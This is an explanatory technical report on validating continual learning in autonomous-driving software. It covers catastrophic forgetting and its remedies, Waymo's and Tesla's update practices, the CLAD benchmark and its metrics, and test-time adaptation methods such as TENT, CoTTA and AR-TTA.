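# Validating continual learning for autonomous driving

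## What continual learning is and what has to be validated

Continual learning means training a model on data that arrive in sequence, so that it gains new abilities without losing old ones. It matters for autonomous driving because driving software depends on neural networks, which learn from examples, and vehicles keep encountering situations that earlier examples didn't cover. The software handles perception (finding and identifying the objects around the vehicle), prediction (forecasting where they will move) and planning (choosing the vehicle's own path). Engineers can change the networks used for any of these tasks after the vehicle has entered service. Validation means showing that the changed system is fit to carry passengers.

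*CLAD* (Verwimp, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses an invented example to show how the need for continual learning arises. A team collects data, trains a model and puts it into service. Users then report that the system fails in snow, does not detect tricycles and misses cars that pass on the right. The engineers gather data on those situations and retrain the model from scratch, but soon there are reports of malfunctions in cities where nobody had collected data. The example is realistic. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in April 2026 after several drove into standing water, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* (2026). Waymo intends its next-generation system to fix that fault and to cope better with snow.

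Each time, the engineers can retrain from scratch, which means training a new network on all the old and new data together. This is slow and expensive, and the company must keep its old recordings. Or they can start from the deployed model, the version now in service, and continue training it only on the new data of snow and tricycles. This costs far less, but the model may get worse at everything else it could do.

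### Catastrophic forgetting and its remedies

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the millions of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. It uses the same weights for dry roads and snowy ones. Training adjusts each weight to reduce the error on the current examples. If those examples all show snow, the calculation doesn't penalize changes that spoil performance on dry roads. The result is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities after training on new data. Verwimp and colleagues trace the observation to work by McCloskey and colleagues in 1989.

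Replay is the most direct remedy for forgetting. Engineers store some of the old examples and mix them into the new training data, so that training again penalizes errors on old material. The result depends on how well the stored sample represents the old data, and the sample has to stay small for replay to be more efficient than full retraining.

Another approach penalizes changes to important weights and needs no old data during the update. Engineers estimate how much the old tasks depend on each weight, then add a penalty term to the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. A common form is λ · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)², where θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its old value, Fᵢ is its estimated importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unimportant weights can still change freely. As tasks accumulate, though, fewer weights remain free, and Lin, Li and colleagues (2025)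 warn in *H2C* that a network under too many such constraints may saturate.

Distillation from the old model penalises changes in behaviour instead of changes in weights. The old model's outputs on a set of inputs become targets, and the loss rises when the new model's outputs depart from them. This preserves the old model's mistakes along with its skills. The industry also uses "distillation" to mean compressing a model, where the purpose is not to protect old abilities. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes distilling large "teacher" models into smaller "student" models that can run on a vehicle.

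An adapter is a small trainable part added to a model whose other weights stay fixed. LoRA, a common kind, adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix and trains only those two. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly, but the vehicle has to drive with the adapter in place, and an adapter trained on successive batches of data can itself forget what it learned from earlier ones.

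Lin and colleagues measured forgetting in motion forecasting, which predicts where another vehicle will be in a few seconds. They used INTERACTION, a dataset of real vehicle tracks from intersections, roundabouts and highway merges, and treated each location as a task. A network learned the locations one after another in a single pass through the data, and predicted six possible endpoints for each test case. The miss rate is the share of endpoints that fell too far from the vehicle's true position. The tolerance was 1 metre sideways and 1 to 2 metres lengthways, depending on speed.

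A network with no remedy for forgetting had a miss rate of 21.64% at the first location, an American intersection, just after learning it. Its miss rate there rose to 28.51% after training on an American roundabout and then to 50.4% after training on a Chinese roundabout, a total rise of 28.76 percentage points. The paper's own method, H2C, combines replay with distillation and held the rise to 0.96 points. It stores a small set of old samples, half selected for diversity and half at random, and trains the network on both the correct answers for those samples and the outputs the network gave when it first processed them.

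A remedy for forgetting can also make it worse. In the same test, the miss rate at the first intersection rose by 37.57 points with DER, an established replay method that selects its stored samples at random. Lin and colleagues suspect an imbalance in the memory, because the second location had twice as many training samples as the first and so took up about twice as much space.

Two of the paper's summary figures need correcting. The paper reports that H2C reduced forgetting by an average of 22.71% over four sequences of five to eight locations, but that figure is in percentage points. H2C removed about nine-tenths of the forgetting seen in the untreated network. The paper also gives 5.26 metres as the average reduction in forgetting measured by endpoint error, but this is the sum over the four sequences, and the average is about 1.3 metres.

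The comparison with full retraining is also less favourable to replay than it looks. On eight locations, H2C stored 0.8% of the data and reached an average miss rate of 5.10%, against 4.14% for a network trained on all the data jointly. On the shorter sequences, H2C did better than joint training. However, Lin and colleagues allowed the joint network only one pass through the data, to match the other methods, and a company retraining a real system would have no reason to stop at one. The experiment also involved no driving, and they leave the effect on planning to future work.

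### What companies are known to do

"Continual learning" refers to activities that pose different problems for validation. The best documented of these in industry is the periodic offline update from fleet data. At Waymo, an automated evaluator called the Critic flags poor driving in fleet records. Waymo then generates better alternatives to the flagged behaviour, trains on them, tests the result in simulation and releases it only once it finds no unreasonable risk under its safety framework. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the same cycle of labelling, retraining and checking.

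The evidence here comes from Waymo itself, which does not specify whether a new round of training starts from the deployed weights or from scratch, or whether it uses any of the remedies above. There is good evidence that Waymo updates its models regularly, but little to show whether those updates are continual learning in the researchers' sense.

Tesla also uses fleet data. In November 2026 it began sending owners a software update with version 15 of FSD (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that still requires the driver's attention. The release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), attribute improved navigation to a model learned from the fleet's route preferences.

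Fine-tuning a general model for driving is a different activity. The abilities it puts at risk include the broad knowledge that made the general model attractive. Waymo is again the clearest case. It used Google's Gemini to train a vision-language model, which handles images and text together, and fine-tuned it on Waymo's driving data. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead, where the lane may be physically clear but the model can signal that the car should take another route. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has dismissed supervised fine-tuning as "getting a haircut with a chainsaw" and said that it belongs in primary training, where he claimed Tesla already does it. He said this on social media, so it is weak evidence of how Tesla trains its networks.

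A system can also learn on the vehicle during use, which is perhaps what the phrase "continual learning" most readily suggests. Musk seemed to promise this in 2015 when he said, "When one car learns something, they all learn it" (Fortune, *how tesla autopilot learns*, 2015), but his remark doesn't require any car to train its own network, because a fleet can share what it learns by sending data to a central computer.

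The clearest documented example is much more modest. It comes from openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system. *openpilot 0.9.9* introduces a program that learns, while the car is in use, the delay between a steering command and the car's response, which varies even between cars of the same model. comma.ai first ran the program in shadow mode, where it calculated the delay but the car did not yet use the result. A related program learns the car's steering ratio. *Source code for selfdrive.locationd.paramsd* limits this ratio to between half and twice the default value and checks that stored parameters belong to the right car model. Both programs adjust single numbers and leave the driving network unchanged.

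Tesla's version 15 uses an owner's parking history to select parking spots, and it saves the location of a speed camera once the driver has twice cancelled the slowdown there. The release notes don't mention retraining weights in the car, and stored preferences would be enough to explain both features. Musk had said in July that cars would gradually remember what their owners do. *特斯拉FSD更懂车主了！* (Zhao, 2026), a Chinese-language report on that promise, noted that Tesla had not disclosed whether the learning would take place in the car or in the cloud. None of this is evidence that a company retrains a driving network in a customer's car.

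After training an offline update, engineers can test one fixed version before releasing it. Learning on the vehicle removes this period between training and release. Shadow mode and hard limits partly compensate for its loss.

### What changes on the road

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Verwimp and colleagues describe a dataset as a sample from a probability distribution P(X, Y | C), where X is the objects, Y is their labels and C is the context (the place, time of day and era). When the context changes, the probabilities change too.

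Sometimes objects change in appearance. A pedestrian looks different in heavy snow than in sunshine. Sometimes the change is in how often they appear. A highway has fewer pedestrians than a city street, so a model that trains on a long stretch of highway gets little practice at recognising them. And sometimes a type of object appears that was not in the training data, like the tricycles.

Verwimp and colleagues assume that the correct label for a given image never changes. This is reasonable for classifying objects such as tricycles but less safe for planning, since the right action at a red light depends on whether local law permits a turn on red.

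Developers limit their exposure to such shifts by defining an operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. The training data may not cover the whole ODD, which might include rain at night, for example, even if the data contain few examples of it. The ODD determines the scope of validation. If an update adds snow to the domain, the developer needs evidence about snow and fresh evidence about the dry roads already included. A company can also shrink the domain. The Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo suspended its service on US freeways in May 2026 because of concerns about flooded roads and construction zones.

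### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares a model's output with recorded driving, so the output does not affect what happens next. The H2C experiment was an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in simulation or on a road, and its actions affect what happens next.

Suppose a planner steers 10 centimetres too far to the right every second. In an open-loop test, each new frame starts from where the recorded car was, so the error stays at about 10 centimetres. In a closed-loop test, the errors add up, and after ten seconds the car is a metre off course, possibly in a position the planner's training data never included.

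The terms are not quite standard. Waymo uses "open-loop simulation" for replayed recordings in which the surrounding traffic does not react to its car. *Continual Drive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) classes such a replay as closed-loop but "non-reactive" if the planner controls its own car, and adds a separate "reactive" test in which other vehicles respond. It helps to check which meaning is intended before comparing results, because an update can look better than the deployed planner in open loop and worse in closed loop, as Li and colleagues found.

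### Backward transfer and the deployed model

The usual measure of forgetting is backward transfer (BWT), the average change in a task's score between the moment the model learned it and the end of training. Let R(i, j) be the score on task j after training on task i, and let there be N tasks. Then

BWT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [R(N, j) − R(j, j)], summing over j = 1, …, N − 1.

The sum omits the last task because training ends as soon as the model has learned it. If higher scores are better, a negative BWT indicates forgetting. Lin and colleagues compute BWT from errors, so in their results a positive BWT indicates forgetting.

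Now consider a deployed model and an update that trains on tasks A, B and C in that order.

| Task | Deployed model | Update, just after learning the task | Update, at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Mean | 0.800 | 0.783 | 0.783 |

Performance did not change between learning and the end of training, so BWT is zero, which indicates no forgetting. Yet the updated model is on average about 0.017 worse than the model it would replace. It was already worse on A and B when it had just finished learning them, and BWT measures only later changes.

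Li and colleagues give an identity that makes the omission exact. For each task, the total change from the deployed model is the change up to the moment of learning plus the change afterwards. For the last task the second part is zero. Averaging over all N tasks gives

final change = average change at learning + (N − 1)/N × BWT.

In the example this is −0.017 + 2/3 × 0. Verwimp and colleagues point out that a poor start can even raise BWT. If the update had scored only 0.80 on task A just after learning it and then recovered to 0.85, BWT would be +0.025, which looks like an improvement even though the final model would be exactly as bad as before.

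The mean also has a weakness, because it treats the three tasks as equally important. If task C made up 80% of driving and the others 10% each, the same update would improve the mean weighted by those shares by 0.009. Evaluators have to choose the weights based on how often situations occur and how much harm a failure does in each, because no formula for forgetting can supply them.

Before releasing an update, developers therefore have to establish whether it is better than the version in service and what used to work but now fails. Li and colleagues ask the same two questions.

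Tesla's publicity for version 15 shows how easily the first question can go unanswered. The company advertises "25x better handling of safety critical cases", but *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), a report on the motoring site paultan.org, notes that Tesla has not defined a critical intervention or stated what it measured the 25x against. Phil Duan, who leads self-driving work at Tesla, did name a baseline, writing that version 15 is 25 times safer than version 14 across the fleet. If the data supported his claim, it would answer the first question but not the second. Two early owners said that their cars had tried to park in a disabled bay. This is a regression, meaning a case the deployed model handled and the update fails, only if version 14 would have avoided the same bays.

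An average score does not show whether an update fails cases that the deployed model passed. Suppose that task C in the example has 100 test cases, of which the deployed model passes 70 and the update passes 72. The update may have gained two cases and lost none, or it may have gained twelve and lost ten. Distinguishing these possibilities requires comparing the two models' results case by case.

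## CLAD: a benchmark built from dashboard-camera images

Most tests of continual learning have had little to do with roads. Researchers usually divide a standard image collection into tasks. In split MNIST, which uses images of handwritten digits, a network learns to tell two digits apart, then the next two, and so on, without seeing the earlier digits again. CIFAR-10 contains photographs only 32 pixels square, in ten classes that include planes, cars, deer and cats. Split CIFAR-10 typically has five tasks of two classes each, as in *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025). Permuted MNIST keeps every digit in every task but rearranges the pixels in a different fixed way for each task.

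Verwimp and colleagues built CLAD, a pair of tests made from dashboard-camera images, to come closer to the changes a car meets on real roads, where other cars don't disappear for good when tricycles appear.

CLAD's developers began by surveying other researchers' work. They searched the 2021 proceedings of CVPR, ICCV and NeurIPS, three leading conferences on computer vision and machine learning, for papers with words such as "continual", "incremental" or "forget" in their titles. They found 60 relevant papers, of which 73% included a classification problem and only 3% included object detection. The classification papers contained 188 experiments. In 90% of these, researchers split a static dataset into random groups of classes, with each class appearing in only one task. Another 8.5% kept the same classes throughout but changed their appearance abruptly, as permuted MNIST does. Only 1.5%,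 or about three experiments, had more gradual shifts.

Later surveys don't settle whether this has changed. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning*, examined 77 papers from conferences in 2022 and 2023, but they counted limits on memory and computing, not kinds of shift. All but three papers limited the number of stored examples, and more than half didn't mention how much computing their methods needed. Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification*, still call the class-split test dominant, but they give no count to support this.

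Individual papers suggest that researchers increasingly use natural data alongside the split datasets, with little sign that natural data are replacing them. *STAR* (2025) uses split CIFAR-10 and split CIFAR-100 and calls them "mainstream". *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) uses CIFAR-10 and CLEAR, a collection of photographs from 2004 to 2014 that the paper presents year by year. *DuoCL* (2026) also combines the CIFAR datasets with several that contain real-world changes.

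### CLAD-C: objects in the order a car met them

The first of the two tests, CLAD-C, is a classification test. Its images come from SODA10M, a dataset of ten million unlabelled and 20,000 labelled dashboard-camera images from Chinese cities. CLAD uses only the labelled images. The cameras saved an image every ten seconds. The labels include boxes around six kinds of object: pedestrians, cyclists, cars, trucks, trams or buses, and tricycles.

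Verwimp and colleagues sorted the training images by time and cut out the objects inside the boxes. They discarded objects that were partly hidden or covered fewer than 1,024 pixels, padded the rest to a square and resized them to 32×32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR image. This produced a stream of 22,249 objects from 3,841 images, taken on three days and three nights between 11 and 21 November 2019.

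A model receives the objects in order, at most ten at a time, and makes a single pass through them. It can store up to 1,000 objects for replay. The data doesn't mark where one task ends and another begins, so the model gets no signal that night has fallen or that the car has joined a highway.

Several changes overlap in this stream. The car moves between highways and city streets often and almost abruptly, night falls gradually, and the weather can change at any time. The mix of objects also changes. For example, the highway images in the training stream contain 4,541 trucks but only 7 pedestrians. Every class except cars disappears for a while and then returns, which never happens in a split dataset.

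### How CLAD-C keeps score

The evaluators test the model at each switch between day and night, six times in all. The score is the average mean class accuracy (AMCA):

AMCA = 1/(|T| × C) × Σₜ Σ꜀ A(t, c)

Here A(t, c) is the accuracy on class c at test time t, |T| is the number of test times, and C is the number of classes. The metric is the accuracy averaged first over the six classes and then over the test times.

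Every class therefore counts equally, however common it is. Cars and trucks make up 77% of the test objects, so a model that recognised all of them and nothing else would have an ordinary accuracy of 77%. Its mean class accuracy would be 33%, which better reflects its failure to recognise other classes, such as pedestrians.

Weighting the classes equally makes the score less precise. The test set has 24,818 cars and 174 tricycles, so one tricycle affects the score as much as 143 cars. If a model is right about half of all tricycles, its accuracy on a random sample of 174 has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points. That alone adds about 0.6 points of uncertainty to the score, and more if many of the tricycles come from the same few scenes. The second and third places in the CLAD-C challenge were only 1.0 point apart.

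Equal weights also don't reflect how harmful each error is, so mistaking a bus for a truck counts as much as mistaking a pedestrian for a truck. The average over test times suits a model that learns while in use, since each intermediate version would be driving. But a company that trains its updates offline releases only the final version, and CLAD-C has no deployed model to compare it with.

The main text of the CLAD paper contains two errors about the test data. It says the CLAD-C test set has 69,881 objects, but that is the total for the second test, CLAD-D. The paper's tables add up to 46,915 for CLAD-C. The text also says the test images were taken on different days and nights from the training images, but 3,214 of the test objects, about 7%, are from 11 November 2019, when some of the training data was also collected.

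### What raised the scores

Plain fine-tuning, which trains on each new batch and does nothing to prevent forgetting, scored 36.8. It was more accurate on classes that had recently been common in the stream. Verwimp and colleagues then tried balanced replay. They divided the 1,000 stored objects equally among the classes and added enough of them to each batch to give every class at least 2b/C examples, where b is the number of new objects and C is the number of classes. With ten new objects and six classes, each class gets at least four examples. Balanced replay raised the score to 53.5.

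CLAD was also used for a challenge at a workshop in October 2021. Forty-nine teams entered the CLAD-C track, and a team led by G. Graffieti of the University of Bologna won with a score of 68.6. The winners reserved 100 memory places for each class and mixed five old objects with five new ones in each batch. They also saved copies of the network's final-layer weights and averaged the old and new versions.

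But the winners also made a change unrelated to continual learning. They enlarged each object from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels and reported that this had a large influence on the result. Enlarging an image adds no information, but the winners suspected that it helped because their network had first trained at that size on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The top three entries differed in so many ways that Verwimp and colleagues don't try to say which choices mattered.

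The third-placed team did publish a breakdown. Kurniawan, Wei and Gong (2021), in *Online Continual Learning via Multiple Deep Metric Learning*, started with a replay method that scored 57.5 on the validation set, the data that teams used to choose between designs. Their largest single gain, 2.1 points, came from lowering the learning rate after 1,000 and 2,000 steps, in a stream that lasts about 2,200 steps at ten objects per step. The learning rate sets how far each batch can move the weights. A schedule like this works when the length of the stream is known, but a fleet's stream has no fixed end.

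Kurniawan and colleagues also tried retraining the final layer on balanced replay data. This raised the validation score from 64.0 to 65.3 but lowered the test score from 64.5 to 62.6. A further change raised the validation score to 66.1, but the test score was 63.0, still below the original. If they had judged by validation alone, they would have submitted a worse model. A company that repeatedly uses the same recordings to choose updates can make the same mistake.

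A later result suggests that forgetting was only part of the difficulty. Zhuang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Online Analytic Exemplar-Free Continual Learning with Large Models*, used a large network trained on ImageNet and kept its weights fixed. The network turned each object into a list of numbers called features, and only a simple classifier on top of it learned from the stream. The classifier's weights have an exact solution:

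W = (Σ XᵢᵀXᵢ + γI)⁻¹ × Σ XᵢᵀYᵢ

Xᵢ holds the features of batch i and Yᵢ its labels, I is the identity matrix, and γ sets a penalty on large weights. Each new batch adds one term to each sum, and its images can then be deleted. The weights come out the same as if the classifier had trained on everything at once, whatever the order of the batches, so it can't forget earlier ones.

In Zhuang and colleagues' comparison, an earlier method with this property, ACIL, scored 55.0 and their own scored 66.3. Their method also generates artificial features for the rare classes, drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the real ones, so that each class has equal weight in training. They attribute the difference partly to this balancing and partly to ACIL having been designed for tasks with separate classes. Their scores aren't directly comparable with the challenge results, because their network has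 304 million parameters, far above the challenge limit, and it is unclear which part of the data they used for scoring. Still, a method that forgets nothing can evidently do poorly on this stream if it has seen too few examples of rare classes such as tricycles.

### CLAD-D: finding objects in whole images

In CLAD-C, the model only has to classify objects that have already been located. CLAD-D tests detection, so the model must also find the objects in a whole image. It has four tasks in sequence: city streets by day in clear weather (4,470 training images), highways by day (1,329), night (1,480) and rain by day (524). The model can train on each task's data many times. During testing, it isn't given the task an image belongs to.

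The score is mean average precision (mAP). A detection counts as correct if its class is right and the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the total area they cover. For each class, average precision summarises the share of detections that are correct as the model lowers its confidence threshold to find more objects. The final score is the mean over classes and then over the four tasks at the end of training.

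The baseline, plain fine-tuning with no remedy for forgetting, scored 59.8. The winning team, from the Hikvision Research Institute in China, scored 74.7. The second-placed entry scored 61.5, and the third scored 59.0, slightly below the baseline.

The winning team used replay and distillation, but its choice of backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, mattered far more. Replacing a conventional backbone, ResNet101, with a Swin Transformer raised the score by more than 15 points, as much as the team's whole lead over the baseline, and cut forgetting from 14.3 to 1.7 mAP. The same kind of replacement had added only about 6 points in ordinary training on another dataset, so the transformer may be particularly good at coping with changed conditions. But the team used replay and distillation with both backbones, and Verwimp and colleagues give no result for the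 transformer without them.

The second-placed team found much the same on a smaller scale. Acharya and Kanan (2021), in *2nd Place Solution for SODA10M Challenge 2021*, report a validation score of 55.4 for fine-tuning and 56.1 for an early version with replay. Training on full-resolution images then raised the score to 59.9, and tuning the learning rate and the model's confidence raised it to 63.3. Their paper gives a final test score of 55.7, but the CLAD paper lists 61.5 for the same entry. Neither paper explains the difference.

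Acharya and Kanan also trained a model on all four tasks together, which shows how much learning in sequence costs.

| Task, in training order | All tasks together | Fine-tuning in sequence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets, day, clear | 68.4 | 51.2 | 17.2 |
| Highway, day | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Night | 72.4 | 62.7 | 9.7 |
| Rain, day | 67.3 | 61.8 | 5.5 |
| Mean | 65.6 | 55.4 | 10.2 |

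Performance drops most on the first task, as one would expect from forgetting. Rain came last, so the model had no chance to forget it, but it still scored 5.5 points lower on rain than when trained on all the data together. There were only 524 rainy images, so training on them alongside the other data probably helped. Measuring only forgetting would miss this loss.

### What CLAD leaves out

CLAD is closer to driving than split CIFAR, but it still simplifies a good deal. CLAD-C uses objects that have already been cropped, so it can't test for what may be the most dangerous perception error, failing to notice an object at all. Both tests use only camera images. The images are ten seconds apart, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres in that time, so a model learns almost nothing about how objects move.

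The benchmark also supplies the correct label with each object. In a fleet, people or other models have to label the data after the drive, and some of those labels will be wrong. *AR-TTA* (2023) reuses the CLAD-C stream to test adaptation without labels.

The training stream covers eleven days of one November in three cities. The CLAD paper opens with an example whose failures include snow and tricycles, but the stream has no snow, and its 221 tricycles all appear by day. The test set has 69 tricycles at night, so it measures whether a model can generalise to them, but on very few cases. The six broad classes provide no way to record the rare events that worry safety engineers, such as a person lying in the road.

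Finally, CLAD involves no driving decisions. Mistaking a truck for a bus may not change the car's path, but a small error in a cyclist's position might. A separate benchmark, *ContinualDrive* (2026), covers updates to the planners that make these decisions.

### The case for simple benchmarks

The tests that CLAD set out to improve on can be defended well, because they need few resources, anyone can repeat them, and their results are easy to compare. *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?* (2021) criticises class-split tests because their classes never return, but predicts that such tests will remain useful for trying out ideas quickly. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, go further and credit these tests with much of what researchers reliably know about forgetting.

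Their main advantage is that experimenters can control how tasks differ. In permuted MNIST, they can set exactly how similar two tasks are by leaving a chosen fraction of the pixels in place. In CLAD-C, nightfall changes the light, the traffic and the mix of objects at once, so if accuracy falls, it is hard to tell which change caused it.

Results on natural data still depend on the experimenter's choices. Korte and colleagues trained a small network to imitate another whose weights drifted along a fixed path. They divided the path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks, keeping the total amount of training the same. Finer divisions changed which parts of the path the network remembered, and reversing the order reversed the pattern. CLAD-D's designers also chose its four tasks and their order, so the 14.3 points of forgetting depend on that arrangement as well as on the model.

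A related problem is that CLAD-C has only one stream, so a method might win because the order of that stream happens to suit it. With a split dataset, researchers can reduce this risk by shuffling the classes and averaging over many orders. *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (2026) warns that in motion forecasting, a developer who relies on a ranking has made an arbitrary choice if a different order reverses it.

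However, Mitchell and colleagues complain that researchers tune methods to the class-split test and then assume the methods will work elsewhere. Hess, Mundt and colleagues (2021) provide evidence in *A Procedural World Generation Framework for Systematic Evaluation of Continual Learning* that this assumption can fail. They built a simulator in which a car with a camera drives along an endless street. The software creates each stretch of road just before the car arrives, and the experimenter sets the weather, the light and the kinds of object that appear. The experimenter can therefore vary conditions that matter on a road while keeping the control of a laboratory test.

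The comparison covered several methods and three kinds of change. When new classes of object were added one after another, methods that limit how much the weights or outputs change gave some benefit. When the weather went from clear to rain, snow, fog and overcast, the same methods did worse than plain training with no protection against forgetting. Simple replay came close to the best achievable accuracy throughout. A developer who chose a weight-penalty method for its results on new classes would have made the system worse at handling snow than plain training would have.

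The third kind of change was fading light, which reduced the accuracy of plain training from 99.2% to 90.9%. Hess and colleagues then described each pixel by comparing it with its neighbours, a decades-old technique that largely ignores overall brightness, and plain training finished at 99.4%. As with the transformer in CLAD-D, a better representation of the image removed most of the forgetting without any continual learning method.

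The simulated streets are simple and the classification task is easy, so these percentages are weak evidence of performance on real roads. But the experiment gives reason to doubt that good results on split classes are enough to recommend a method for driving. Simple tests help researchers work out why a method forgets, and they should have almost no influence on a decision to release it.

### Other data in natural order

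CLOC and Wanderlust, two benchmarks from 2021, also present their images in chronological order. CLOC uses a very large collection of online photographs, and the model must predict where each was taken. Its labels are easier to get than CLAD's because they are just locations, but recognising a place in a holiday photograph is very different from driving. Wanderlust tests object detection on images from a camera that one person wore for several months of daily life. It covers a much longer period than CLAD-C and its scenes recur naturally, but they are seen from a pedestrian's point of view.

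Work with other sensors includes *Learning from Mistakes* (2025), which presents a method for recognising places from the scans of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The method estimates how difficult each scan is from the model's error on it, and uses this estimate to choose scans for replay. The paper reports consistent improvements over earlier continual learning methods on several benchmarks. However, place recognition is used to work out where a car is, so it doesn't test whether the car can still recognise a cyclist after an update.

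*Uncertainty-Guided Never-Ending Learning to Drive*, by Lai, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, addresses labels and driving decisions, two of CLAD's omissions. Its system, ∞-Driver, learns to plan a path from unlabelled driving video and processes each new image only once, apart from those it stores. Five "teacher" networks estimate how the camera moved between frames and, from that, the path the driver took. A "student" network learns to plan using this path as its training target. Where the teachers disagree, the system smooths the estimated path using neighbouring estimates and discards the least credible examples. It stores the most uncertain of the remaining examples for replay, on the reasoning that the student can learn the most from them.

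The system needs some labels to start with, so the teachers first trained on about 109,000 labelled images from Boston. In the main experiment, the student then went through about 430,000 images from ten locations in Germany, Singapore and the United States, one location after another. Lai and colleagues arranged the data by city, so the images weren't in the order that any one car would have encountered them.

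After training with 3,000 stored examples, the student's predicted positions were off by 0.66 metres on average. DER, the replay method that increased forgetting in Lin and colleagues' experiment, had an error of 0.76 metres, and two other replay methods had errors of 0.85 and 1.29 metres. The average loss on earlier locations was 7 centimetres for ∞-Driver and 14 for DER. When Lai and colleagues instead trained the systems on ten million frames of YouTube video, ∞-Driver's lead narrowed, with a final error of 1.13 metres against 1.18 for DER. These are open-loop errors, and the training targets are whatever the drivers in the videos did, including their mistakes.

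## Adapting a perception model while the car drives

∞-Driver learned from unlabelled video in a laboratory, where its developers could test the result before anyone relied on it. In test-time adaptation, a model instead changes itself while in use, learning from the images it is classifying. This is appealing for driving because a car that enters fog can't wait for engineers to collect foggy images, label them and release an update.

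*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) explains how adapting a model while it is in use differs from ordinary continual learning. The model has no labels and usually no stored examples to learn from, and it sees each batch of images only once. It risks losing the general ability that engineers validated before deployment.

### How a model adapts without labels

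The method that needs the least computation updates normalisation statistics. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal signal x to γ(x − μ)/σ + β, where μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are trained weights. The layer normally uses the μ and σ of the training data. Fog lowers contrast and shifts these signals, so an adapting model recalculates μ and σ from the current images without changing the trained weights.

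TENT, a widely used method from 2021, also adjusts γ and β to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summing over the classes c.

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over several classes and low when it concentrates it on one. With two classes, an even split has an entropy of 0.69 and a 95:5 split has 0.20. Minimising entropy makes the model more confident, which helps if the class it rates most probable is usually correct.

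CoTTA, from 2022, uses two copies of the network. The student copy learns to match the predictions of the teacher copy, and the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's:

θ_teacher ← λθ_teacher + (1 − λ)θ_student, where λ is typically 0.999.

A single misleading image barely changes the teacher. But at ten updates a second, the original weights' share of the teacher halves about every 70 seconds.

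None of these methods can distinguish a confident correct prediction from a confident wrong one. Suppose a model gives a tricycle in the rain a 60% probability of being a cyclist. Reducing entropy raises that probability, so the model is more likely to make the same mistake with the next tricycle and to learn from it again. After many such updates, the model may assign almost every image to a few classes, which researchers call model collapse.

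In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) tested adaptation methods on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object with slowly changing artificial corruptions. On the easiest version, an entropy-based method called ETA raised accuracy from the unadapted model's 33.9% to 43.2%. On the hardest, it lowered accuracy from 1.27% to 0.32%. Success in mild conditions is therefore poor evidence that a method is safe in severe ones.

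### AR-TTA: adapting to CLAD-C and SHIFT

Unlike shuffled photographs, consecutive frames from a drive show much the same objects, so the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a small batch may reflect a queue of trucks more than a change in the weather.

*AR-TTA* tests how much this matters on two datasets. In the first test, a network trained on the first of CLAD-C's six day and night sequences, then adapted to the other five, which contain 17,092 images, in batches of ten. The labels of those images were used only for scoring. The second test used SHIFT, a dataset from a driving simulator. The network trained on clear daytime scenes, then adapted to 14 other combinations of weather and time of day, with 380,667 images in all. The control in each test was the same network left unchanged.

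| Accuracy (%) | CLAD-C | SHIFT | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 81.3 | 93.5 | 56.5 | 18.1 |
| New statistics for each batch | 71.1 | 85.1 | 75.0 | 26.9 |
| TENT | 71.5 | 82.7 | 76.7 | 29.2 |
| CoTTA | 72.6 | 77.4 | 75.7 | 15.5 |
| RMT, replaying all training data | 75.3 | 95.9 | 83.1 | 30.5 |
| AR-TTA | 83.7 | 94.8 | 78.8 | 32.0 |

Nearly every method beat the unchanged model on the artificially corrupted images, often by a wide margin, but on CLAD-C all six earlier methods in the comparison did 6 to 10 points worse than the unchanged model. As in Hess and colleagues' simulator, doing well on one kind of change did not carry over to another.

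Recalculating the statistics for each batch (second row of the table) loses ten points on CLAD-C because it estimates μ and σ from only ten similar objects. The loss can't come from forgetting or accumulated error, since this method changes no trained weights and carries nothing over to the next batch. On SHIFT, errors do seem to accumulate. CoTTA scored 88.2% in the first condition, a cloudy day, and 66.2% in the last, a foggy night, while the unchanged model fell only from 97.9% to 90.7%.

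AR-TTA keeps the original statistics and blends in the current ones, giving the current ones more weight when the distributions differ more. It also uses a teacher and a student, and it mixes each new image with one of 2,000 labelled images stored from the original training. On CLAD-C, the teacher and student alone scored 71.1%. Adding the blended statistics raised this to 83.8%, and adding the stored images left it at 83.7%. Nearly all the improvement over earlier methods therefore came from keeping the original statistics.

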